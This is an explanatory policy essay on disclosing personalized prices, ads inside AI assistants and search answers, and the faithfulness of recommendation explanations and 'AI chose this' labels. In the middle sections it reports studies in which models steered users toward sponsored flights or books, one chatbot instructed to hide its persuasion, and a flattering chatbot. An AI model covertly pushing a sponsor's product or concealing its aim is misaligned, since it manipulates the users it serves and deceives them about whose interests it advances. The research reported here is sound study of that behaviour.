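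New York's definition of "addictive feed" would make such a warning riskier, because the state's law on minors applies the term to personalized feeds whether or not anyone is addicted to them. Most readers wouldn't know that "addictive" had a special legal meaning. A state defending the warning under a stricter test would need good evidence that the feeds carrying it cause addiction and that the warning reduces the harm.

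### From a notice to a ban

New York's legislature has since gone from requiring companies to disclose personalized prices to voting to ban them. On 4 June 2026 it passed the One Fair Price Act, which would prohibit companies from setting individual prices using data that could be traced to a person or device, such as browsing history or income. Godoy (2026) reports in *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data* that loyalty programs and discounts for groups such as seniors and teachers would remain legal.

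As of early December, there appear to be no reports that Governor Kathy Hochul has signed or vetoed the bill, though New York governors often act on bills at the end of the year. Maryland and Connecticut had already passed bans. New Jersey's governor signed one on 23 July, according to ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026). New York City's council approved its own in November, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*.

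The bill would also require companies to disclose when an algorithm makes their prices fluctuate automatically, as when a concert ticket costs more for everyone because demand is high. The 2025 notice instead covers the use of a particular customer's data. If New York kept that notice alongside the ban, the notice would apply mostly to the discounts that remained legal, where retailers least want to display it.

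The ban may also be harder to defend in court than the notice. Devlin names the One Fair Price Act among the laws most vulnerable to the reasoning in *RealPage*, because the act could restrict what pricing software recommends. A state can argue that setting a price is conduct, not speech. If a court disagreed, the ban would have to survive intermediate scrutiny, while the notice might still need to pass only the *Zauderer* test.

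## What should people be told when an AI assistant picks the sources or products?

A shopper who searches a shop's website for running shoes gets a ranked list. The shop's software may have put its most profitable pair first, but she can still scroll down to the thirtieth. If she asks an AI assistant instead, she may get a single recommendation and a paragraph about why it suits her.

To recommend a shoe, an AI assistant typically runs one or more searches, retrieves a few dozen candidates and passes the most promising to a language model, which names one or two and describes them. The user can't see which candidates were dropped, or whether a shoe is missing because the search never found it, because it scored badly or because the model left it out. The same is true of sources. An answer about a town council's decision may link to three articles, which the reader can check, but the reader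 can't see which other articles the assistant passed over.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* that in an AI assistant, the same model chooses which products to highlight and how to frame them, and adapts its language as the conversation goes on. A shop's ranking software can move a shoe up the list, but it doesn't usually rewrite the shoe's description for a customer who has just mentioned bad knees.

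Hiding the alternatives seems to help sponsors. An earlier study found that most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative when their instructions gently favored the sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on that finding by testing ways for users to resist such recommendations, using twelve models. Asking for a table cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models, and to zero in two from OpenAI, probably because a table has to include the cheaper flight. The chats were simulated, and a company could presumably write instructions that favored the sponsor in tables too.

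### What the rules give the user

Article 50 of the AI Act requires telling people that they are interacting with AI. It covers chatbots and should also cover AI search that writes answers. According to the European Commission, the notice should help people calibrate their trust in the system and avoid relying on it too much. But it doesn't do much for someone choosing a hotel, because the notice would be the same whether the assistant had compared every hotel in town or named one because the owner had paid.

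EU consumer law does more about payment, banning search results that hide paid placement, and its general ban on misleading omissions applies alongside Article 50. An assistant whose provider secretly took money to name a hotel would probably break at least one of these bans. But neither requires the provider to explain why the assistant named a hotel that paid nothing. The provider of a shopping assistant that compares different sellers may have to publish its main ranking criteria, as comparison sites do, but only in general terms. The Digital Services Act's duty to explain recommendations applies to online platforms, and a chatbot that writes its own answers isn't clearly one.

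For AI agents, the Commission's guidelines ask for more. Agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". (Article 50 itself mentions only the first.)

This works well for outsiders. If an agent emails a hotel to ask for a late checkout, the hotel learns that it is dealing with software and which guest sent it. The agent should also identify itself to the guest at key steps, such as when she authorizes a booking, but that tells her only who gave the agent its authority, not who profits from its choices. The agent could truthfully say "I am acting on your behalf" even if its provider earned a commission from the hotel and had told it to prefer hotels that pay.

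The disclosure is more useful when the agent openly belongs to a seller. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which people can talk to after clicking an ad in ChatGPT. If such an agent began with "I'm an AI acting for a shoe shop", customers would have a good idea whose interests its advice served.

### How ChatGPT and Google mark ads

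ChatGPT shows ads to adults on its free plan and on Go, a low-cost plan. The ads were available in 89 countries by October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. They normally appear below the answer. The label originally read "Sponsored" and sat at the top left of the ad box. In June it became "Ad" and moved to the right side, as Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* (2026) reported.

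In *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, Snyder describes screenshots from May 2026. A line beneath a Volkswagen ad read "Ads do not influence answers you get from ChatGPT", with a link to four screens about ads and personalization. The link was missing beneath a Hilton ad. Snyder, a lawyer at an advertising industry body, argues that people learn less from a disclosure they see only some of the time.

Each ad in ChatGPT has a menu with an "About this ad" option, which gives an explanation on request. OpenAI has also become more open about how money affects the choice of ad. In February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, the most relevant would come first. The company's current help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, says the ranking considers relevance and advertisers' bids, among other things. This sounds a lot like Meta's auction, except that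 the prediction can draw on what someone has just typed. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model interprets the conversation and runs the auctions.

OpenAI promises that the ad system is separate from the chat model and that advertisers can't shape, rank or alter answers. In February it added that answers are "optimized based on what's most helpful to you". Users have no practical way to check either claim, and the first covers only ads. Snyder wants assistants to disclose affiliate and shopping deals too, since these are harder to spot than an ad in a box.

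Google puts some ads inside the answers from AI Mode, its conversational search, which had over a billion monthly users by May 2026. PPC Land's *Google AI Mode ads blend into answers* describes a user who told AI Mode he wanted a new coffee maker. A paid listing appeared in the middle of the recommended models, with the same layout as the others except for a small "Sponsored" tag. Juozas Kaziukenas, who posted the screenshot, argued that an ad in that position influences how people read the answer even if the advertiser can't change its wording.

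During 2026, Google has also announced or tested other formats that bring ads closer to the answer:

- Under "Highlighted Answers", an ad can join AI Mode's own list of recommendations. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) explains that the ad includes an "independent AI explainer" written by Gemini, Google's AI model, and carries the label "Sponsored".
- Text ads that look like ordinary AI Mode responses, with "Sponsored" above them, appeared in a test that Schwartz (2026), in *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode*, reported in September.
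- An October experiment mixed paid and unpaid products in one carousel, under headings such as "Sponsored" and "All products". Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products*, looked at screenshots and couldn't tell whether the items under "All products" were ads. Google told him that it labels every sponsored listing.

Schwartz has written about search for a living for years, so if he couldn't tell, most shoppers probably can't either.

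The word "independent" in the first format also needs qualifying. Google may well give the advertiser no say over the explainer, but the explainer appears because the advertiser paid for the ad around it. A shopper who sees "Sponsored" above a paragraph by Gemini could reasonably wonder which parts the sponsor paid for.

Ads are also getting more common. In July, *Google AI Mode Shows Ads On 1 In 3 Commercial Keywords* (Southern, 2026) covered an analysis in which AI Mode showed text ads for nearly a third of commercial search terms. The answers rarely cited the advertisers as sources, which is some evidence that buying an ad doesn't buy a citation. By November, one answer had four sponsored placements, according to *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026).

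*Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports Google's claim that people click on the sponsored listings about as often as on regular product results. That could mean the ads are useful, or that people don't notice which results are ads.

*Expanding AI transparency in ads* (Sharma, 2026) describes another Google disclosure, a "How this ad was made" panel that shows whether generative AI created or altered an ad. The panel is a generated-content label and doesn't explain why someone was shown the ad.

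Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of ads, so users don't have to wonder whether an advertiser bought a place in the conversation. But Claude still chooses which sources and products to mention, and its users can't see any more of the options it rejected than ChatGPT's users can.

### Whether people notice, and whether labels help

In a survey of only 48 people for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 64.6% called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable. Sponsored material is also hard to recognize in a conversation.

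The best evidence comes from Salvi and colleagues, who ran two experiments with 2,012 frequent readers of e-books. Each person picked a Kindle book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalog as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Afterward, they asked participants whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, toward which books. The last column gives the average share of these guesses that were correct, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

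| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to pick sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning beforehand | 55.5% | 35.1% |
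| Chatbot told to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placement had little effect on which books people chose, but persuasion had a very large effect. The label and warning together lowered the share choosing sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a range from a 12-point drop to a 1-point rise, so the result doesn't prove that labels are useless. But even a 12-point drop would have left the chatbot far more persuasive than the search engine.

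Participants don't seem to have fully taken in the labels. They could keep their book or swap it for $1, and they chose again after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points among people who had talked to a persuading chatbot, and it fell just as much among those who had seen the labels all along.

How well the table's results apply to a real product depends on which row that product resembles. ChatGPT's ads are closer to the second row than the third, because they sit below an answer that, according to OpenAI, they can't affect. If OpenAI keeps its promise, the 61.2% isn't a forecast for ChatGPT. Google's explainers are harder to place, because a model is writing about a product whose seller has paid. Choosing a free e-book is also a low-stakes decision, and people may resist more when they are spending €100 of their own money.

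Telling people what a chatbot has been instructed to do may work better than only labeling it as AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a political policy. Without a label, the conversation shifted people's views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent AI label, the shift was 13.1 points. A third group saw the label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal, and their views shifted by 6.3 points.

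The AI label failed even though 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it, probably because they already knew what it disclosed. In every group, 98–99% knew they had been talking to an AI, whereas the chatbot's instructions were new to them. Nobody has shown that the same thing would happen with shoes. The experiment also can't separate the effect of learning the chatbot's aim from the effect of learning that it was supposed to hide that aim, though I expect the second to annoy people much more.

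Warnings can also change what people think of a chatbot without much changing how they respond to its advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flattered its users, with 2,610 participants. A basic AI label had no measurable effect. Warnings about the flattery lowered trust by less than a fifth of a standard deviation and had limited effect on how much people followed the chatbot's advice. *LLMAdBench* (2026) noted in September that there was still little research on labels for chatbot ads.

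### One running shoe, three notices

Suppose a woman asks an assistant for a running shoe for wide feet that costs less than €100. The assistant retrieves 40 shoes, 12 of which meet both conditions, and recommends a pair at €95. Another of the 12 has equally good reviews and costs €70. If she buys either pair, the shop pays the assistant's provider a 5% commission, €4.75 on the first or €3.50 on the second.

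If a manufacturer pays for an AI assistant to mention its shoe, a shopper can learn from a label such as "Ad, paid for by the manufacturer" that the shoe may not be there on merit. If the manufacturer didn't pay, there is no label, and she may wrongly conclude that nobody makes money from the recommendation, when in this example someone earns €4.75 from it.

When a shopper asks an AI assistant to pick a shoe, a useful label would be "Picked from 12 shoes that match your budget and width. See the other 11." She could then find the alternatives, such as a €70 pair. "An AI picked this shoe" would be a poor label because she already knows that. The provider can produce the list from its records, without relying on the model's own account of its reasons. If the assistant also used something from an earlier chat, such as her knee trouble, the label should mention that. The list would still omit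 any shoe the search failed to retrieve.

A statement of interest could begin "We earn €4.75 if you buy this pair", but it matters more whether the provider has told the assistant to favor higher commissions. The next sentence could be "The assistant doesn't take commissions into account" or "We've told the assistant to prefer shops that pay us more". This kind of information made a difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

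All three notices would fit more easily under a single recommended shoe than under every post in a feed. It is harder to ensure that the statement of interest is true. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that such a disclosure depends on what the company reports, and argue for making it binding and auditable. An auditor could change the commission on each pair of shoes, ask the assistant the same question a few hundred times, and see whether its recommendations shifted toward the pairs with higher commissions.

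## Do explanations of recommendations inform people?

A notice like "Picked from 12 shoes that match your budget and width" discloses the selection and gives the shopper a reason for it. Streaming services and shops have offered reasons for years, often with a line like "Because you watched..." above a row of films. Such a line may help people choose, but it may also just make the item more attractive, or give a reason that had little to do with the system's choice.

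### What an explanation is for

*Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2012) distinguishes seven aims for explanations. The last column of the table lists a possible way to test each one on a service that recommends films.

| Aim | What the explanation should do | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works | Can people predict what it will recommend next? |
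| Scrutability | Let people tell the system it is wrong | Do the recommendations change after they correct it? |
| Trust | Raise confidence in the system | Would people rely on it again? |
| Effectiveness | Help people decide well | Do they like the film as much as they expected? |
| Persuasiveness | Get people to try or buy | Do more people play the film? |
| Efficiency | Help people decide faster | How long do they take to choose? |
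| Satisfaction | Make the service easier or more pleasant to use | Do people like the explanation? |

The aims of an explanation often conflict. Suppose a service recommends a three-hour war film to a woman who loves its lead actor but rarely finishes anything longer than two hours. "Stars your favorite actor" is quick to read and makes her more likely to press play. If the service adds "but it's three hours long", she is more likely to choose well, but the service may lose a viewing.

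Transparency and trust can also conflict. If a streaming service told a viewer that it picked a film because she once left a trailer running, she would understand the system better but probably trust it less.

An explanation can help someone decide without revealing anything about why the system chose the item. Tintarev and Masthoff give the example "It is a funny comedy", which may be all a person needs to know, even if the system recommended the film because people with similar ratings liked it. So when a company reports that its explanations work, it matters which of the seven aims it measured.

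### Early experiments with films and books

Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl ran the best-known early experiments on explaining recommendations. They used MovieLens, a film recommendation site at the University of Minnesota, and published the experiments in 2000 as *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*. MovieLens predicted how someone would rate a film from the ratings of users with similar tastes, called "neighbors".

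The researchers asked 78 users to imagine a free evening and $7 for a cinema ticket. Each user looked at 21 recommendations, each with a different kind of explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to see the film. A simple bar chart that grouped the neighbors' good ratings and bad ratings separately did best, averaging 5.25, compared with about 4.5 for a recommendation with no explanation. Some explanations scored slightly lower than none, including a complicated graph of how similar each neighbor was.

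That experiment measured persuasion, so a chart that raised the average from 4.5 to 5.25 could have steered people toward films they would like or films they would dislike. The researchers ran a second experiment with 210 users to see whether explanations helped people pick films they would like, but the results were inconclusive.

In 2005, Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney separated the two effects in *Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion*. They had 34 people use a book recommender called LIBRA, in three steps:

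1. The system recommended a book without revealing its title or author. It explained the choice with a chart of neighbors' ratings, with words from the book's description that matched the person's tastes, or with the books that had most influenced the recommendation.
2. The person rated the book from 1 to 5, going only by the explanation.
3. The person read about the book on Amazon, as a substitute for reading the book itself, and rated it again.

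With the neighbor chart, people's first ratings were on average 0.74 points higher than their second. With the matching words, the average difference was close to zero, partly because overestimates and underestimates canceled out. But the first ratings were still somewhat related to the second with the matching words, while with the neighbor chart they were almost unrelated.

The kind of chart that made MovieLens users most eager to see a film was a poor guide to books. This makes sense, because a system that recommends books similar users liked will nearly always produce a favorable chart, whether or not the book suits the reader.

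Tintarev and Masthoff found that people may prefer the explanation that helps them less. In one experiment, people judged digital cameras from short descriptions, then read Amazon reviews and judged them again. Some descriptions covered the features the person had named as important, while others always gave the price, brand and type. People rated the personalized descriptions higher, at 3.27 against 2.38 on a seven-point scale, but judged the cameras more accurately with the fixed ones. People gave the camera the same rating before and after reading the reviews in almost 45% of the cases with fixed descriptions.

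Neither result holds everywhere. When Tintarev and Masthoff had people watch short films instead of reading reviews, they no longer preferred the personalized explanations. In the camera experiment, a bar chart of other customers' ratings didn't lead people to expect too much. Several participants distrusted charts that drew on only six customers or in which everyone liked the camera. Even if customers like a company's explanations, the company can't safely conclude that they are choosing better.

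### How services produce explanations

Most explanations of recommendations come from one of four sources:

- **The person's history.** The service looks for something the person watched or bought that resembles the new item, and writes "Because you watched..." with its title.
- **Similar people.** "Customers who bought this also bought..." describes a pattern in other people's behavior.
- **Features of the item.** The service matches facts about a film, such as its genre or cast, to the person's apparent tastes.
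- **A language model.** The service gives the model the item, some of the person's history and perhaps a score, and asks it to write a reason.

An explanation can describe the real cause of a recommendation, but this is hard with modern recommender systems because they represent people and items as numbers without labels like "likes submarines". One workaround is to run a second, much simpler recommender alongside the main one. Whenever both suggest the same film, the service shows the simpler system's reason, which may differ from why the main system suggested it.

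Suppose a streaming service recommends a new submarine thriller to a man who once watched an older submarine film. The service recommends anything that scores above 0.50 (the numbers in this example are invented). To find out what produced the score, its engineers run the model again with one piece of information removed each time.

| What the model has to work with | Score | Does the service still recommend the thriller? |
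|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.62 | Yes |
| Everything except the older submarine film | 0.60 | Yes |
| Everything except the thriller's popularity this week | 0.31 | No |

The simple recommender would probably explain the thriller with "Because you watched" and the title of the older film. This explanation is plausible and its facts are true, since he did watch that film and both films have submarines. But the service would have recommended the thriller even if he hadn't watched the older film, so "Popular this week" would be closer to the real cause. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the recommendation.

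The difference matters if the man tries to act on the explanation. If he is tired of submarines, he may delete the older film from his history. The thriller will stay where it is, and he'll reasonably conclude that the controls don't work.

The test can miss some causes. If the man had watched two submarine films, removing either one might not change the recommendation, while removing both might bring the score below 0.50. The engineers would have to try combinations, and they might find that no single fact was the cause. They could also miss something important by testing only the man's data. If the service added 0.15 to the score of every film it produced, "Popular this week" would be an incomplete reason because it would leave out the service's interest in promoting its own films.

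### What Facebook left out of "Why am I seeing this?"

Researchers can check part of an ad's explanation from outside the platform by buying ads themselves. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues did this on Facebook in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018). They recruited 35 volunteers, mostly through coworkers and family, to install a browser extension that recorded each ad and the explanation behind its "Why am I seeing this?" button. They then bought ads aimed at those volunteers and compared Facebook's explanations with the choices they had made as advertisers.

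The ads were bland suggestions to spend a vacation in Saarbrücken or Nice. Campaigns aimed at fewer than 20 people often failed, so the researchers mixed the volunteers' contact details into lists of hundreds or thousands of strangers from public records. To reach the volunteers, they also bid about three times what Facebook suggested. Of 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer. The table shows what those volunteers could read. Some campaigns tested several things at once.

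| What the researchers did as advertisers | What the explanation contained | Campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Required two or three traits at once | Only one of them | 79 |
| Uploaded contact details and also chose one or two interests | Only an interest | 36 |
| Chose a trait supplied by a data broker | The broker's name, but not the trait | 3 |
| Excluded people with a certain trait | Nothing about the exclusion | 3 |
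| Chose no location | A statement that the advertiser might want people in the volunteer's current location | 65 |

When an ad targeted traits of the same type, Facebook's explanation always showed the most common one. For example, the researchers targeted one campaign at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), and the explanation mentioned only video games. Photography would have been more informative to the recipient because it narrowed the audience more.

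An advertiser could exploit this. For example, a lender that wanted to reach people with a revealing interest, such as gambling, could require that they also have a far more common interest. If Facebook followed the same pattern, its explanation would tell recipients only about the common one.

The worst omission was perhaps the contact lists that advertisers upload. A volunteer might have read that an advertiser wanted to reach people interested in electronic music, when the advertiser had uploaded her email address. One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation, in *Facebook's 'transparency' efforts hide key reasons for showing ads*, that people they had reached through uploaded contact details saw "no mention at all" of this.

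Facebook was more careful about locations, writing only that there "may be other reasons" for the ad, so Andreou and colleagues call those explanations misleading but not incorrect. They don't think Facebook intended to mislead anyone, and suspect it filled in the location automatically when the advertiser left it blank.

The volunteers weren't typical Facebook users, but this hardly weakens the main finding that explanations could be incomplete, because a single ad with a missing reason is enough to prove it. The audit can't show how often ordinary advertisers combined traits in these ways, or how many people the explanations misled.

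It also covers only ad targeting. Andreou and colleagues set aside ad delivery, because its outcome depends on every competing bid.

### What has changed since the audit

Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues (2026) report in *A Year Under the DSA* that Facebook's explanations now distinguish better between the advertiser's choices and the platform's. They analyzed 48,511 explanations that a browser extension collected from users in Germany, including Facebook explanations from 2017 to 2025. Since a redesign around 2023, Facebook has listed what the advertiser asked for separately from the topics its own systems inferred. If the clinic's ad for blood-pressure checks reached a woman through both, she could see that the clinic asked for adults in her city and that Facebook associated her with health videos.

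Facebook's explanations used to mention specific facts such as a person's employer or education, but Benzaamia and colleagues found that the redesign removed them. The explanations also became vaguer about where the data came from. *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (Burgess, Carah and colleagues, 2024), which examined Facebook and Instagram and drew on ads collected in Australia, is less favorable to Meta. It found that the explanations didn't always match how the ad system works.

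Other platforms in the German study varied widely in how specific their reasons were. On Instagram, 99.6% of the reasons included a specific value, such as an age range or a named interest, and on X 76.8% did. On YouTube, 98.9% were as general as "Your activity". X's explanations mostly referred to the advertiser's wishes, and none mentioned X's own algorithms.

A specific reason can still be wrong, so these percentages don't measure accuracy. Benzaamia and colleagues tested accuracy separately on YouTube. They created four new user profiles, ran 60 searches on subjects such as car rental with each, and found 11 ads that all four received. For the profile with personalization and search history switched on, YouTube's explanation listed its search terms as a reason for the ad. For the others, it listed only the time of day and general location.

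The most likely explanation is that all four profiles got the ads because of their searches. If so, YouTube withheld the main reason from the people who had asked for less personalization. But a campaign can use several kinds of targeting, and 11 ads is a small sample.

Google's public ad database also misreported how an ad was targeted. The researchers bought a YouTube ad, chose France as the location and left every other targeting option open so that Google's software could find the audience. The database listed demographic information and contextual signals as choices the advertiser had made. Either Google's software had used them and the database wrongly attributed them to the advertiser, or nobody had used them. Anyone investigating an ad with a skewed audience could therefore blame the advertiser for Google's decision.

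### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a convincing reason for almost any recommendation, including one that another system made. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) describes the usual problem, in which the explanation comes after the recommendation and "may not reflect the evidence that actually influenced the decision".

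Explanations of recommendations can be uninformative partly because developers often train the models that write them on customer reviews. They use reviews because few datasets record why a system recommended something. A review that praises a restaurant's fries and friendly staff explains why the customer liked it, but not why an app recommended it to someone else. *FIRE* (2025) shows that such models often produce generic praise or irrelevant detail for items on Amazon, Yelp and Tripadvisor.

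Generated explanations may not even describe the recommended item correctly. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (2025) split such explanations into separate statements and checked each against evidence. Only 4.38% to 32.88% of the statements agreed with the evidence, depending on the model and dataset. Some of the others may have been true but missing from the evidence. Today's best language models would probably do better, since they are far more capable than the specialized systems tested here.

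An explanation can get the facts about an item right and still misstate why it was recommended. *HELM* (2026), a framework for evaluating recommenders that use language models, is meant to assess whether an explanation accurately reflects the reason for the recommendation. But its automated check compares what the explanation claims about an item with the item's actual properties. That check can catch invented facts, but it would pass "Because you like submarine films" for a thriller with a submarine in it, even if the system recommended it for another reason.

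An explanation can also be true of the item but irrelevant to the person. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) tries to measure this failure. For example, a service might truthfully praise a film's battle scenes to someone who watches for the dialogue. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) makes a useful distinction between explanations that are faithful to how the model reached its prediction and those that are faithful to why the customer actually made a choice. Someone may decide to watch a thriller because it features a submarine, even though the service recommended it because it was popular.

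Some developers try to close the gap by making the explanation part of the selection. In *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?*, the system learns to write explanations that improve its own predictions. Its explanations matched or beat those of competing methods on measures of both kinds of faithfulness. In *Neutralizing Popularity Bias*, the system writes guidelines about the user's preferences, uses them to choose items, and then shows the guidelines to the user. This is more promising than writing a reason afterward, because the text may affect the result. But the system may also use other information, so developers would still need to change the text and see whether the recommendation changes.

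*From latent factors to language* (Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues, 2025) tests a simpler recommender, which describes each person as a mixture of user types and predicts scores on the same scale as ordinary ratings. A language model turned this information into written explanations, and 326 people judged them for qualities such as transparency and trust. With this design, the explanations can be based on how the recommender actually works. However, the transparency ratings reflect how the explanations seemed to participants, who couldn't see whether the model had left something out.

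People's approval is also a weak test because even explanations that aren't factual can persuade people to accept a recommendation, according to earlier evidence cited in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026). The paper's own experiment included explanations that a language model was told to write without any truthful information about the person's preferences or the system's method. Comparisons like this are valuable because a company that looked only at acceptance might never notice that its explanations were false.

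### Do people understand the "main parameters"?

Researchers don't appear to have directly tested whether people understand the main parameters that EU platforms must publish. There is reason to doubt that many do, because even some people interested enough to look up X's exact weights misread them, concluding that one report cancels 468 likes.

Terms and conditions are probably a poor format for explaining recommendations. Verfassungsblog's *Action Recommended* (2023) cites research by the Center for Democracy and Technology in which users preferred information about recommender systems to be visual, interactive, personalized and accompanied by controls. Terms and conditions can offer little of this. The article also argues that "main parameters" is vague, and that telling people they are seeing something because they liked similar content gives them little insight.

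Facebook publishes "system cards" that describe its recommender systems, but the card with the main parameters for notifications appeared blank until an update in March 2025 (Fabbri, 2026, *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*).

Researchers could easily test this directly by giving a platform's description to one group but not another, then showing both groups pairs of posts and asking which post in each pair the feed would rank higher for a certain user. They could also ask what that user should do to see fewer arguments. If those who read the description did no better than the other group on either task, it would have failed at both transparency and scrutability, even if its language was plain.

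### What a legal duty to explain can guarantee

A law can require companies to explain why they show an item, put the explanation next to it, and distinguish the advertiser's choices from the platform's. Such rules seem to have had some effect on Facebook. Benzaamia and colleagues found that its explanations changed at about the same time as EU privacy and platform rules did, although Facebook may have had other reasons to redesign them.

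A law can require the reasons platforms give for recommendations to be true, but someone has to be able to check them. Researchers can check reasons that concern an advertiser's choices by buying ads themselves. They can't rerun Meta's ad delivery system or YouTube's homepage with one fact about a person removed, so they depend on what the platform discloses about its own choices.

If the law gave them enough access, auditors could test whether the stated reasons affect recommendations. They might take 1,000 "Because you watched..." explanations at random, remove the stated reason from each calculation and count how often the same item would still have appeared. A count of 900 would suggest that most of the stated reasons made no difference, though the auditors would also have to check for overlapping reasons. The audits required by the Digital Services Act don't seem to go this far. *Beyond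 the Checkbox* (2026) reports that YouTube's auditors changed the settings for recommendations and checked that the results changed, which tests the controls but not the explanations. It also criticizes audits for overlooking how people experience those controls.

A law can't easily require that people understand an explanation, because companies can't force anyone to read it. But it can require companies to test their explanations. EU rules already require drug manufacturers to consult patients about whether package leaflets are clear and easy to use. If platforms had a similar duty, they would at least learn which explanations people misread.

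A duty to explain the selection doesn't guarantee better decisions, even when the explanation is faithful and people understand it. The platform could truthfully tell the woman who saw the clinic's ad that it expected her to respond because she watches videos about health. She would then know why she was shown the ad, but not whether she should have her blood pressure checked. To help her decide that, lawmakers would have to require facts about the item, including its drawbacks, which may not have affected the selection.

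## Does saying "AI chose this" change what people believe or choose?

An "AI chose this" label without a reason gives people no information about the item, but it can still change how they respond. In several experiments, people were less likely to believe or choose something after learning that AI had picked it. In others, similar labels made people share or click more.

### Why the item has to stay the same

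Suppose a news app labels some stories "Picked by AI" and others "Picked by our editors", and readers click less often on the AI-picked stories. The label might have put them off, or the AI might have picked duller stories. To find out which, researchers show everyone the same story and decide at random who sees which label. Any difference between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, then comes from the label.

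*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) varied the style of financial advice separately from its stated source. People rated advice written in an expert's style more highly than advice in a typical AI style. An expert label also raised ratings compared with no label. A study that compared a real adviser's text with a chatbot's, each under its own name, could not have separated these two effects.

Experiments that show people the same item under different labels usually have to lie to some of them about where it came from. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes how to avoid this by finding human advisers whose advice happens to match the AI's. It also reanalyzes data from Vodrahalli and colleagues, who did deceive people by labeling identical advice on everyday tasks as coming from either a human or an AI. People changed their minds by similar amounts under both labels.

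The measured effect of an AI label also depends on the comparison group. The label might look harmful compared with an expert label but make no difference compared with having no label. For a law on selection labels, the relevant comparison is with no label, because most feeds have none now.

### News stories recommended by AI, an expert or a friend

*Unintended Consequences of Disclosing Recommendations by Artificial Intelligence versus Humans* (Ma, Huang and Dennis, 2024) reports the two randomized experiments that come closest to testing a selection label on a feed. The researchers labeled social media news stories as recommended by AI, an expert or a friend.

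The AI label reduced belief in true stories, the expert label increased it, and a friend's recommendation had inconsistent effects. None of the three materially changed belief in false stories.

So the AI label made people worse at telling the two apart. If readers rated true stories 5 out of 7 for believability and false stories 3, the gap would be 2 points. If an AI label then lowered the true stories to 4.5 and left the false ones at 3, the gap would shrink to 1.5. (These ratings are invented.)

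The label also changed why people liked, commented on and shared stories. People are normally more likely to engage with a story they believe. The AI label weakened that link, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favor what fits one's existing views, became the main influence. People's trust in the recommender explained only part of these effects.

*Artificial Intelligence Recommendations Amplify the Sharing of True and Fake News* (Ma, Dennis and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, found something different. In three US experiments, AI labels made people more likely to share both true and false stories. In the first, an AI agent's recommendation worked much like a human expert's. The second presented the AI as a more machine-like algorithm and found the same result, and the third confirmed it after generative AI had become common. The researchers think people treat the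 label as a sign of approval and share the story on instinct.

The two papers conflict on true stories, since the AI label reduced engagement with them in the first and increased sharing in the second. It isn't clear why, but the difference could come partly from what each experiment asked and when, because asking people whether they believe a story may make them more careful about sharing it. Neither paper supports policymakers' hope that selection labels will protect people from fake news, as belief in false stories didn't fall in the first and sharing of them rose in the second.

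These results may depend on the word "recommended", which sounds like an endorsement. X's system can put a stranger's argument at the top of a feed because it predicts that the user will reply, even though nobody has vouched for the post. A label such as "Shown because you might reply" would be harder to mistake for approval and might not encourage sharing in the same way. A label on the whole feed also wouldn't single out one story.

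### Job openings matched by an algorithm

In *Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching*, Bana and Boudreau (2023) varied the label on a real platform without deceiving anyone. The platform offers short paid projects to students at a US university. For each of eight jobs, the employer chose keywords, such as "Information Technology", and software searched students' LinkedIn profiles for them. An employer and an algorithm had therefore both helped select every student who got an email about a job.

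That made either label true. The researchers randomly told about a third of the 4,534 students that the recommendation came from the employer and another third that it came from an AI matching algorithm. The rest got the email without a stated source.

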